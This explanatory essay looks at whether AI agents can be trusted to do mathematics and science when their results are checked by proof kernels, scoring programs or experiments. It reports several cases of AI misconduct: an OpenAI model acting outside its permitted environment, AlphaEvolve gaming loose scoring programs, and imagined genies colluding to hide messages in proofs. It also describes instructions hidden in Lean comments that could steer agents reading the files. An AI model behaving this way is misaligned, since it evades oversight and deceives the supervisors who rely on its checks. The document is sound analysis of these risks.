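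The filter rejects any false yes, so a genie can cheat only by withholding a proof it has found. Christiano expected the threat of destruction to prevent this. Commenters objected that the genies could all withhold their harmless proofs and submit only one containing a dangerous message. They might do this without communicating, if each could work out what the others would do in the same position. Christiano replied that a genie that cared most about its own survival would not cooperate with the others, but he later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

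*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed the wider category of oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. A later post, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, describes a stricter form of the filter, in which the checker reports one bit and discards the proof, so the user learns only that her theorem is true. This is much safer, but it helps only someone who already knows which theorem she wants. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof, as saying that he often finds it much harder to come up with the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

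AI companies now publish whole proofs because mathematicians want the ideas in them. A Lean file also contains names and comments that do not affect whether the kernel accepts the proof, and a file with millions of lines has room for almost anything. There is no sign that an AI system has hidden a message in a proof. But other AI agents increasingly read these files, and an instruction in a comment might affect an agent more easily than a coded threat would affect a mathematician.

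These early discussions were mostly about what could get out through the filter. Christiano thought that containing the AI was probably possible, but containment has turned out to be the more pressing problem for the agents of 2026.

### What an agent does on the way to a proof

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behind the unit distance disproof had acted outside its permitted environment in other tasks, and that the company paused access to it.

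This gives no reason to doubt the disproof, which nine mathematicians had examined. But they could not have learned from their work on the proof how the model would behave elsewhere. Checking a result does not show how the agent behaved while producing it. If an agent finds a proof on computers it had no permission to use, the proof is still valid and the kernel will accept it.

Most searches also end without a finished proof to check. AlphaProof Nexus found nothing in 344 of its 353 searches, and GPT-6 Astra failed on nearly all of Epoch AI's 68 problems. In many of these attempts, the agents worked for hours. A supervisor who relies on the checker alone therefore learns nothing about most of what her agents have done.

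OpenAI designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and it attributes both the successes and the risk to this trait. Such a model keeps trying after an approach fails, which lets it solve hard, open-ended problems but also gives it more opportunities to take actions nobody wanted. Earlier models tended to stop at an obstacle and return to the user.

A research problem could bring this out. A search for a proof runs into many obstacles, and a good agent looks for a way around each one. Its supervisor wants it to work around a failed lemma but to treat a limit on its permissions as final. When she says "prove this however you like", she means by any mathematical method, but she may never have spelled out where the mathematics stops and the computer system begins. If the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms, no mathematical method will work, and an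 agent that never gives up can only try to get around the limits on its permissions. A strict checker may add to this pressure, because it rules out the easier option of submitting a bad proof.

Stating the limits clearly at the start may not be enough either. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that examines the session as a whole, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

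OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited internal access. The test is modest evidence because OpenAI ran and graded it, using situations the developers already knew about. OpenAI stresses that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

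The monitor is also a much weaker check than Lean's kernel, because it has to assess what a series of actions is leading to, while the kernel only checks whether a proof follows the rules. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. No equivalent of the kernel exists for conduct, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept and how many bad actions to risk missing.

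Some people hoped to avoid this problem by building a system that could only prove theorems. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, who thought it might be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent. Such a system might learn a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns by practising against itself, without abstracting as deeply as people do. AlphaProof comes close to this description. It can only choose tactics, so it has hardly any way to cause side effects unless it writes a tactic that runs some other program.

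But general language models have since overtaken specialist provers on open problems. These general models can write programs, operate a computer and follow instructions they come across in a file. AlphaProof's designers got much of its confinement without extra work, but anyone who uses a general model to look for proofs has to build it separately.

### How Epoch AI isolates its agents

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a system for FrontierMath Erdős that does this and still leaves the agent a lot of freedom. The agent works in a container, a walled-off software environment, with full use of the command line. It can write and run programs, do computer algebra, keep notes and delegate tasks to other agents. It cannot reach the internet, so Epoch AI provides an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

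A second container, also offline, holds a clean copy of Lean and the checker, Comparator. Only the text of the agent's Lean file leaves the agent's container. The agent could alter its own copy of Mathlib or of the problem, but this would not affect the check, because the checker uses separate copies.

| Feature | What it helps to ensure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No network | The agent does not affect other systems | The container could have a flaw |
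| Offline library | The agent can consult the literature without going online | The agent cannot find results newer than 2022 |
| Separate checking container | A wrong proof fails even if the agent has tampered with its own tools | The kernel, Comparator or its sandbox could have a fault |
| Statements fixed in advance | The proof answers a question that a person chose | The translation into Lean could be wrong |
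| Limit of $300 and 72 hours | A hopeless search ends | Someone could set or measure the limit wrongly |

Isolation may do little harm to the agent's mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an earlier test on conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, in which neither the library nor the tools for delegating and keeping notes changed how many the agent solved. But those conjectures are mostly of uncertain significance, and probably little has been published about them. Losing access to recent papers might matter more for an agent working on a famous problem.

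The fixed statements are good but not perfect. Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 from Formal Conjectures, had AI translate the other 18, and asked Bloom to review the translations. Epoch AI acknowledges that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

The spending limit did not work as intended because Epoch AI had metered Astra at another model's prices. When an attempt had actually cost $300, the agent's budget display showed about $160. The agent had done nothing improper, but it paced its work by the wrong figure.

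Epoch AI designed this system to protect its scores. Adamczewski and Bloom list only attacks that get an unearned proof accepted, and conclude that users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and Comparator's sandbox. That list covers the risk of a false result, but anyone worried about side effects would also have to trust the container that holds the agent, because an agent that escaped could do damage without submitting a proof.

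Checking a proof can itself be unsafe, because a Lean file can run programs as it compiles. Comparator's sandbox contains those programs, but a mathematician who opens the same file in her ordinary editor, perhaps just to see whether the blue check marks appear, may run them on her own computer with her own permissions. The agent's work can therefore have side effects that begin after its search has ended.

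Within these limits, the agent decides how to approach the problem, which programs to write and whether to aim for a proof or a disproof. It can't choose the question or decide when to stop. Each attempt runs until the agent succeeds or reaches a limit. The agent also gets no credit for a useful answer to a related question. For example, mathematicians might consider an Erdős conjecture settled for now if it were proved to imply the Collatz conjecture, but Epoch AI's system would count that proof as a failure.

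Epoch AI could let an agent choose its own questions and still keep it offline, but it would lose the protection that fixed statements provide. If the agent writes both the theorem and the proof, Comparator has no independent copy of the theorem to compare with the submission. Someone would have to read each statement and all its definitions afterwards to find out what the agent had proved. Also, no one would have considered beforehand whether the theorem was safe to look for.

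### True theorems that do harm

It is hard to imagine anyone misusing the answer to a problem about coloring infinite graphs. Cryptography is different because the security of a signature or cipher depends on some mathematical problem being hard to solve, so a theorem that gives a fast enough way to solve that problem also gives a method of attack.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents two such attacks, which the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other applies to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model worked largely on its own, and each attack cost roughly $100,000. The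 researchers mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and later verified the results.

HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker tries to recover the secret key by lattice reduction, a method that improves the description of the grid one block at a time. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed that the new attack roughly halves the necessary block size. The work grows roughly exponentially with block size, so halving the block reduces the work to about its square root. If an attack had needed 2¹²⁸ operations, for example, it would now need about 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a large organization.

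On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition in which NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic says neither attack currently affects any system in use. It was much better to find the weakness then than after millions of devices relied on HAWK. The same mathematics would have been just as correct later, but whether it helped or harmed people would have depended on who was using HAWK and who learned of the attack first.

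A proof checker can't screen out harmful results. Someone could state an attack on a cipher as a theorem that a certain procedure recovers the key within a given number of steps, and the checker would accept a valid proof of it like any other. Formal verification might even make the result more dangerous, because an attacker would no longer need to find out whether the method works.

The kernel would check a theorem with the opposite implication in the same way. One of the ten results that OpenAI published in August, with Lean proofs, shows that finding the lattice point closest to a given point is hard in general, even approximately. Cryptographers may find this more reassuring than the attack on HAWK, although a problem can be hard in its worst cases and still be easy for the keys that people use.

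*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a mathematical AI to fund and equip an organization that would prevent dangerous AI research. It describes attacking the most widely used forms of cryptography as "the first and most obvious use", and adds that, with careful formal definitions, the AI might also find unknown security holes in software. An AI that can output only proofs could therefore be very dangerous if its user asks the right questions.

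Christiano's yes-or-no filter would reduce this danger but not remove it. If the filter revealed only that a cipher has a fast attack, other people would still learn that one is worth looking for. He also conceded that his procedure, which was meant to stop the genie from picking the worst solution, could not help if almost every solution was dangerous.

A person who sets the questions can deal with most of this by staying away from ciphers in use, or by warning their designers before publishing. Researchers asked the AI systems in Anthropic's project to look for weaknesses, but an agent told to find something interesting about lattices might come across an attack nobody asked for and publish it with everything else. There is no known case of this so far, but the more freely agents choose their questions, the less sure a supervisor can be of having ruled it out.

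### Demanding proofs about actions as well

If proofs make an agent's results trustworthy, one could also ask for proofs about its actions. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a version of this, and the general approach is now called "guaranteed safe AI". Before an AI system acts, it would have to supply a proof that the action is safe. The proof would need a formal model of how the world responds to actions and a formal description of what must not happen, and it would show that nothing forbidden can happen under the model. A simple program would check the proof and block the action if the check failed.

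This has the same attraction as Lean. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people can validate such proofs whether or not the AI that wrote them is aligned (has the goals its developers wanted). They distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to expect safety. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI will very likely find the weak point.

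The events of 2026 support part of this case. AI models found faults in Lean that people had missed for years, which is the kind of search Tegmark and Omohundro worry about. Proofs have also become far easier to produce, as they expected. But several of those faults were in the kernel, the program that checks proofs and was supposed to make their authors' intentions irrelevant.

Critics object that such a proof is only as good as its model of the world. It establishes that an action is safe if the world behaves as the model describes. A kernel can check the reasoning from the model to the conclusion, but not whether the model is accurate. This resembles misformalization, except that Green could say what he had meant by his own problem, while people have to learn by observation how a power grid or a human reader will behave.

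Even a model of a computer program can be wrong. The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem was possible because a text-handling function's logical definition disagreed with its compiled version. The function was small, and people had written both versions. A hospital or a financial market is much harder to model, because its behaviour can depend on things like human psychology or the weather.

Some of these proofs could still be useful despite the objection. Engineers build processors and operating systems to follow a written specification, so they can model a container fairly accurately. A proof that no program inside it can open a network connection would be worth having, even though it would assume that the hardware works as described. But a proof that publishing a certain theorem will harm nobody would need a model of everyone who might read it. Formal proofs could therefore help contain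 an agent long before they could show that an agent is safe to run outside a container. They might be most useful for systems that designers can keep small enough to describe completely.

### When the argument holds

The argument for a broad mandate does work if a supervisor arranges the following:

- The agent runs in an environment from which it cannot reach other systems, and someone monitors that environment in failed runs as well as successful ones. The check takes place in similar isolation.
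- A person who understands the problem approves the formal statement and its definitions, preferably before the search starts.
- Comparator or a similar tool checks the proof with current versions of independently written kernels, and the supervisor keeps the proof so that she can recheck it after later repairs.
- Someone who knows the field has considered what people could do with the answer, whichever way it comes out, and has decided who should see it first.

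A supervisor who meets these conditions can leave all the mathematical choices to the agent, and those choices are nearly all the work of a search. Epoch AI's benchmark nearly meets the conditions, and Astra solved problems on it that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

In the swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran, the agents chose their own questions and wrote mostly in prose, so there was usually no approved statement and no proof for a kernel to check. If the agents wrote everything in Lean, a kernel could check their proofs, but the statements would still be unapproved.

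Good behaviour under these conditions is also weak evidence of what an agent will do without them. An agent with no network connection has had no chance to misuse one. A hundred correct proofs are good evidence of its mathematical ability, but they give its supervisor very little evidence of how it would treat other people's computers if she gave it internet access.

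## Fields where a program can score the result

Other fields have no kernel, but a supervisor can set up something close to one if the result she wants is an object a computer can test. Suppose she wants a graph with 50 points, no triangles, no loops of four edges, and as many edges as possible. A short program can count the edges and look for forbidden loops, no matter who or what produced the graph. Programs can also score circle packings, sorting algorithms and recipes for training neural networks.

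Such a program usually returns a number, which can guide a search as well as check its result. For example, a graph with one forbidden loop scores slightly worse than a graph with none, so the search can rank unfinished attempts by score, without the language model that AlphaProof Nexus needed for this.

### Evolving programs

The simplest search starts with a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score improves. It often gets stuck at a mediocre graph that no single change improves. Google DeepMind's FunSearch instead varies a program that constructs the object. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FunSearch as among the first systems to use a language model to get results on open problems. FunSearch found record-size cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line, in a certain finite geometry)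 and better rules for packing items into bins.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses the same loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the goal, a simple starting program and a scoring program.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them.
3. A computer runs each variation and scores what it produces.
4. The better variations join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

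Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that searching among programs helps because many exceptional objects have short descriptions. The Hoffman–Singleton graph, the best graph for the 50-point problem, has 175 edges, but a short program can construct it. The many messy graphs where a simpler search gets stuck may have no short program, so a search among programs is less likely to run into them.

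FunSearch evolves a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needs millions of suggestions from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of suggestions, from a stronger model. Georgiev and colleagues mostly had it evolve programs that search for an object rather than construct one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can thus produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates.

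### Sixty-seven problems

The team, which included Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported on all of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Some of the 67 already had a proven best answer, which AlphaEvolve could at best match.

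One of the improvements concerns the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as you can see by arranging coins around another of the same size. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, often in fields where its members were not experts. But AlphaEvolve did much better when the person writing the prompt knew the subject. In one finite geometry problem, it immediately found better constructions after being told only that a better one was possible. In another problem, it could not beat the record until the team gave it code for a known type of set.

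Some of AlphaEvolve's records did not last. It raised a bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584 for a problem comparing the sums and differences of sets of whole numbers. People then raised the bound to 1.1731 with methods closer to the ones they had used before.

### What a loose scoring program lets through

The first problem the team tried involved finding a function with certain integrals. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a very irregular function for which the estimates were far off, which gave it impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". Like reward hacking in provers, it requires no intent, because the loop keeps whatever scores well.

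A problem about triangles shows how such a mistake can arise even when every object is genuine. The problem is to find the smallest fraction of all possible triangles that a large graph can contain if it has a fraction ρ of all possible edges. If ρ = 1/2, the answer is zero, because the points can be split into two equal groups with every edge between the groups and none within them. If ρ = 2/3, the answer is 2/9, which three equal groups connected in the same way achieve. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer for every ρ, so the team knew the curve that AlphaEvolve should find.

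AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. Each was plotted as a point, with its fraction of edges on the horizontal axis and its fraction of triangles on the vertical axis. The scoring program joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and smaller areas scored better. Soon AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which should have been impossible.

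The straight lines caused the problem. Between ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 2/3, the true curve bulges upwards. At ρ = 0.6 a graph must contain at least 14.2% of all possible triangles, but the line from (1/2, 0) to (2/3, 2/9) passes through 13.3%, so no graph corresponds to that point. AlphaEvolve had placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

The team repaired the score with two easily proved facts. Removing edges never creates a triangle, so a graph's fraction of triangles is also an upper limit on the minimum for every smaller ρ. Each new edge completes at most one triangle with each other vertex, so the minimum rises by at most three times the increase in ρ. The new scoring program drew a horizontal line to the left of each graph's plotted point and a line of slope 3 to its right, then measured the area under all of these lines. With only the two graphs above,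 the limit at ρ = 0.6 is the smaller of 2/9 and 3 × 0.1, or about 22%, which is above the true minimum of 14.2%. To lower this limit, AlphaEvolve had to find a graph near ρ = 0.6. Its results then converged to the correct curve.

Rounding can cause similar trouble. For the kissing number, the scoring program added up the overlaps between spheres, so a valid arrangement should score exactly zero. But computers round most coordinates, so the total is often tiny rather than zero. The team accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ as a starting point, then used simple mathematical results to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. One way is to scale up the centres of the outer spheres and round their coordinates to whole numbers. If no two of these points are closer together than the farthest one is from the origin, their directions differ by at least 60 degrees, and spheres placed in those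 directions will not overlap. The squares of these distances are whole numbers, so a computer can compare them without rounding.

Exact arithmetic is slower, so for another problem the team tried both a fast scoring program that rounded and a slow one that used exact fractions. A strict final check is enough to keep a false result from being published, but if the fast program is too loose, the search may spend all its time on objects that will fail that check.

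The team took a few hours on average to set up a problem, but other users may need longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering unstated constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

### Right answers rejected and wrong ones accepted

Two benchmarks use this kind of check to test AI on open problems. HorizonMath has 101 problems, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50. Adamczewski and Bloom, who chose Lean for their own benchmark, explain what can go wrong with both.

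HorizonMath includes problems that ask for an exact formula for a number. It accepts a formula whose value matches the number to high precision, but a match can be a coincidence. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is less than a trillionth short of the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744, so a check that tolerated an error of a trillionth would wrongly treat the two as equal. More digits would expose this coincidence, but no finite number of matching digits proves that two expressions are equal. HorizonMath advises treating accepted formulas as conjectures. It also uses a language model, which can make mistakes, to reject answers that merely contain the number's digits.

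A checking program can also reject a correct answer. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from its set because their checking programs could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. Georgiev and colleagues risked a similar error in a problem about points and lines. A program that rounds numbers cannot determine whether a point lies exactly on a line, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction made the check exact but ruled out some legitimate arrangements.

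A more basic limitation is that many questions have no object that would settle them. One of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark is that every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample. It found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner has four. If the conjecture is true, no counterexample exists, and an agent that can only submit polygons will never settle the question. An agent working in Lean could prove the conjecture instead. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems in its object-based set have no solution of the required kind.

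Adamczewski and Bloom add that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, so nobody can put them in this form.

### Cases that nobody tested

An example can prove that something exists. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but it doesn't show that 594 spheres won't fit. Showing that would require a proof that covers every possible arrangement, and the best proof so far rules out only arrangements of 869 or more spheres.

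A correct score can mislead when people generalize from a few cases to all of them. AlphaEvolve searched for sets of N numbers with few different sums and few different products, in arithmetic modulo a prime p, with N close to √p. The best known sets have about N^1.5 of each. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The scores were correct, but results for some primes don't establish a better exponent than 1.5 for all of them, though it would have been natural to announce one.

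The team studied the construction and concluded that the advantage came from N being small and would not last as N grows. The relevant quantity is log log N, which increases by only 0.69 when N is squared. Testing much larger primes would have used far more computing and revealed very little, so the team learned more by working out why the sets did well.

In another case, a search for small Kakeya sets led to a general proof. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible in a finite space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. The team scored each program on many large primes, to favour constructions that would work for all of them. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found sets with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, for primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, another Google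 system, derived a formula for the size and a proof in prose, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The result now covers infinitely many primes, including those too large to test.

This worked because the proof was elementary and Mathlib contained what it needed. The proof in four dimensions involved elliptic curves, which put it beyond AlphaProof, so the team had to check it by hand.

### A faster program

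Engineers have also used AlphaEvolve for practical work such as data-centre scheduling and circuit design, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The system compiles and scores each new version and returns only correct, top-ranked programs to the pool.

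A new version of such code that runs twice as fast and passes every test could still fail on an input the tests left out, such as one that makes an intermediate number too large for the chip to store. AlphaEvolve's mathematical programs had comparable weaknesses. One arranged n thin triangles to cover as little area as possible, starting from a known method for powers of two. When n was one more than a power of two, it put the extra triangle far from the others and wasted area. Tests on powers of two alone would have missed this. Similarly, a recipe that trains a small neural network faster may not help with a large one.

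A faster program may also use more memory or be too convoluted to maintain. An engineer can include memory use in the score, since AlphaEvolve can optimize several quantities at once. Running the search also costs money. Georgiev and colleagues found that running more searches in parallel produced good results sooner but needed more language model calls in total.

Security is harder to score because it is a claim about everything an attacker might try, and no scoring program can measure resistance to an attack that nobody has thought of. A program can return the right answer every time and still reveal a secret key through small differences in how long it takes. It can also correctly implement a weak scheme. Any working implementation of the HAWK signature scheme would have passed the same functional tests before and after Anthropic announced its attack. Engineers can test for known attacks,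 and they can sometimes prove that code matches its specification on every input.

### What carries over from formal mathematics

A scored object, like a formal proof, can be checked without trusting whoever found it. Quanta reported in April 2026 that AlphaEvolve was not publicly available, but anyone can check its arrangement of 593 spheres. Rival systems can also compete on equal terms. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system, built on the same idea, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

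Unlike Lean, a score can also rank results, but only by the quantity someone chose to measure. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant", which measures how complicated the structure between them is. The score led AlphaEvolve to the right examples, but the mathematicians recognized what was interesting about them when they read the code it produced and noticed that, for certain sizes, the structures were enormous hypercubes, which nobody had asked for or expected.

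These fields lack a shared checker. Every Lean proof goes through the same kernel, so many people have reason to look for its faults. A scoring program is usually new for each problem, and perhaps only one team reads it. The soundness bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026 required specially built input, whereas AlphaEvolve found flaws in scoring programs during ordinary searches, without being told to look for them. A supervisor can still let such a system choose its method, provided its programs run in isolation, but she has to put much more work into the check than she would with Lean.

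She may also have trouble noticing when the check has failed. Georgiev and colleagues caught the mistake with the triangles because they already knew the true curve and saw a score that beat it. On an open problem, nobody knows the best possible score, so a small gain from a faulty scoring program looks the same as a real improvement.

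## Laboratory science and other work that must be tested against the world

A program can score a graph or a sorting algorithm because the whole object is inside the computer, but a researcher has to run an experiment to find out whether an enzyme cuts DNA in a living cell or whether the powder in a furnace is the predicted compound. The second claim about delegation is that an AI agent could pursue any hypotheses it chose because experiments would rule out the wrong ones, as the kernel rejects invalid proofs in mathematics.

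Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent AI discoveries have come from areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics, and that checking results in the life sciences is more complex and expensive.

### A proof and an experiment compared

| Property | Checking a formal proof | Testing a hypothesis by experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | Usually a little computing time | Staff, materials and instruments, again for every test |
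| Delay | Seconds to hours | Days to years |
| False acceptance | Very rare, unless the author exploits a bug | Often 5% of false hypotheses, by convention |
| Dependence on the setting | Same answer on any computer with the same software | Answer may vary with the sample, the instrument or the laboratory |
| Side effects of checking | Almost none inside a sandbox | Uses up materials and can endanger people, animals or the environment |
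| Building on accepted results | Others can cite the theorem without checking it again | Others often have to repeat the experiment first |

Faster thinking does little to shorten the wait for laboratory results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a chemical sample that Claude analysed in under 25 minutes, compared with the 30 minutes to an hour a chemist needs. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Most of those four days probably went on something other than analysis, so instant analysis would have saved very little time.

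Side effects are also harder to avoid. Epoch AI can keep an agent offline while it searches for a proof, and can check the proof offline too. A laboratory experiment can't be confined to a computer, because it is an action in the physical world. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's new biology laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect humans, and that human scientists carry out all its experiments. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not rule out letting Claude operate the equipment later, with safeguards.

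### A thousand hypotheses

The difference in false acceptance matters more than it may seem. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 25, or 2.5%, are true. A laboratory tests them all. Its test detects 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, which are conventional targets in many fields. Then other laboratories repeat the test on whatever passed:

| Stage | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share that are true |
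|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 25 | 975 | 2.5% |
| Passed the first test | 20 | about 49 | 29% |
| Passed one independent replication | 16 | about 2.4 | 87% |
| Passed a second replication | about 13 | about 0.1 | 99% |

After the first test, 71% of the positive results are wrong even though the error rate is only 5%, because there were 39 false hypotheses for every true one. Replication removes most of these errors, but it also rejects some true hypotheses. After two replications, almost half of the 25 true hypotheses have failed at least one test.

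The 2.5% is the share of Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved. It is only a convenient number here, since nobody knows what share of hypotheses are true, and that share must vary greatly between fields. But positive results often fail when someone repeats the work. In 2015 a large collaboration of psychologists reported its attempts to repeat 100 published studies. Nearly all the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did.

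If the checker wrongly passed only one false hypothesis in a million, the first test would leave the same 20 true results and, on average, 0.001 false ones. Nobody would need to replicate the results, just as mathematicians had no false theorems to weed out after AlphaProof Nexus's failed searches.

This difference grows as people build on earlier results. If a conclusion depends on ten experimental findings, each with an 87% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 25%. A proof in Lean can depend on thousands of theorems from Mathlib without this loss of certainty.

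More hypotheses also make replication more expensive. If AI proposes 100,000 hypotheses of the same quality, nearly 6,900 will pass the first test. Replicating those once, at $1,000 each, would add about $6.9 million to the much larger cost of the first tests. False hypotheses would account for $4.9 million of the replication cost.

The quality of hypotheses could fall as their number rises. If only 0.5% of them are true, just 7% of the positive results are true after the first test and 56% after a replication. But if AI chooses hypotheses well enough that 25% are true, the share is already 84% after the first test. AI's effect on the cost of science therefore depends heavily on whether it makes better guesses or just more of them.

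All this assumes that the replications are independent. Suppose half of the 49 false results passed because of a fault shared by both laboratories, such as the same flawed analysis software. Those results would pass again, and fewer than 40% of the replicated results would be true.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran into a fault of this kind. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and its software decides what to try next. In 2023 the team reported in Nature that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted over 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted that these materials would be stable.

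The software identified each product by comparing its X-ray scattering pattern with the one expected from the predicted structure. In 2024 a group of researchers including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London reviewed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds.

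In the predicted structures, each element had its own positions in the crystal. In many real compounds, two elements share the same positions at random, and their X-ray patterns can look much like those of the predicted structures. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, acknowledged that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

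The A-Lab's robots worked in 2023, but the lab misidentified the powders they made. Repeating the process would have produced the same powder, the same X-ray pattern and the same wrong identification, so the lab could have replicated its results indefinitely without finding the error. Software for reading X-ray patterns has presumably improved since then, but someone or something always has to interpret the data from a laboratory instrument, whereas Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects a proof.

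### An enzyme system found in a virus

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported a discovery Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. The new system, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences.

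The researchers asked Claude to search public databases for interesting, undescribed reverse transcriptases. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 agent sessions worked for 21.5 hours without human intervention. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the agents narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed repeats while reading raw DNA. It counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature before reporting the find.

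Anthropic later gave the same sequences to seven of its models. The four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was pasted into the prompt. One model's rate fell to 32% when the DNA was in files and the model could choose from a large set of analysis tools. Infobae reports that in 39% of those attempts, the model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat.

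Anyone can check that the repeats exist by looking at the sequence, which is about as easy as checking a graph for forbidden loops. Determining what they do requires laboratory work, and nobody has established that yet. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Anthropic's own researchers (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), reports experiments showing that infected bacteria produce distinct pieces of RNA from the repeats. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that this does not establish whether the RNA interacts with the enzyme, or even whether the enzyme is active. So far, the system resembles CRISPR only in structure. Amodei nevertheless told the UN Security Council that the finding, which he called preliminary, "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism".

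A 2021 paper on a virus called MarsHill had already identified the enzyme and proposed an associated RNA, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene.

A few days after the announcement, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already been working on the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, which relays the New York Times' account, says the team had studied the system for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three of them. Mestre wants to know whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly from his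 team's work, which he fears Anthropic may have used to train later models.

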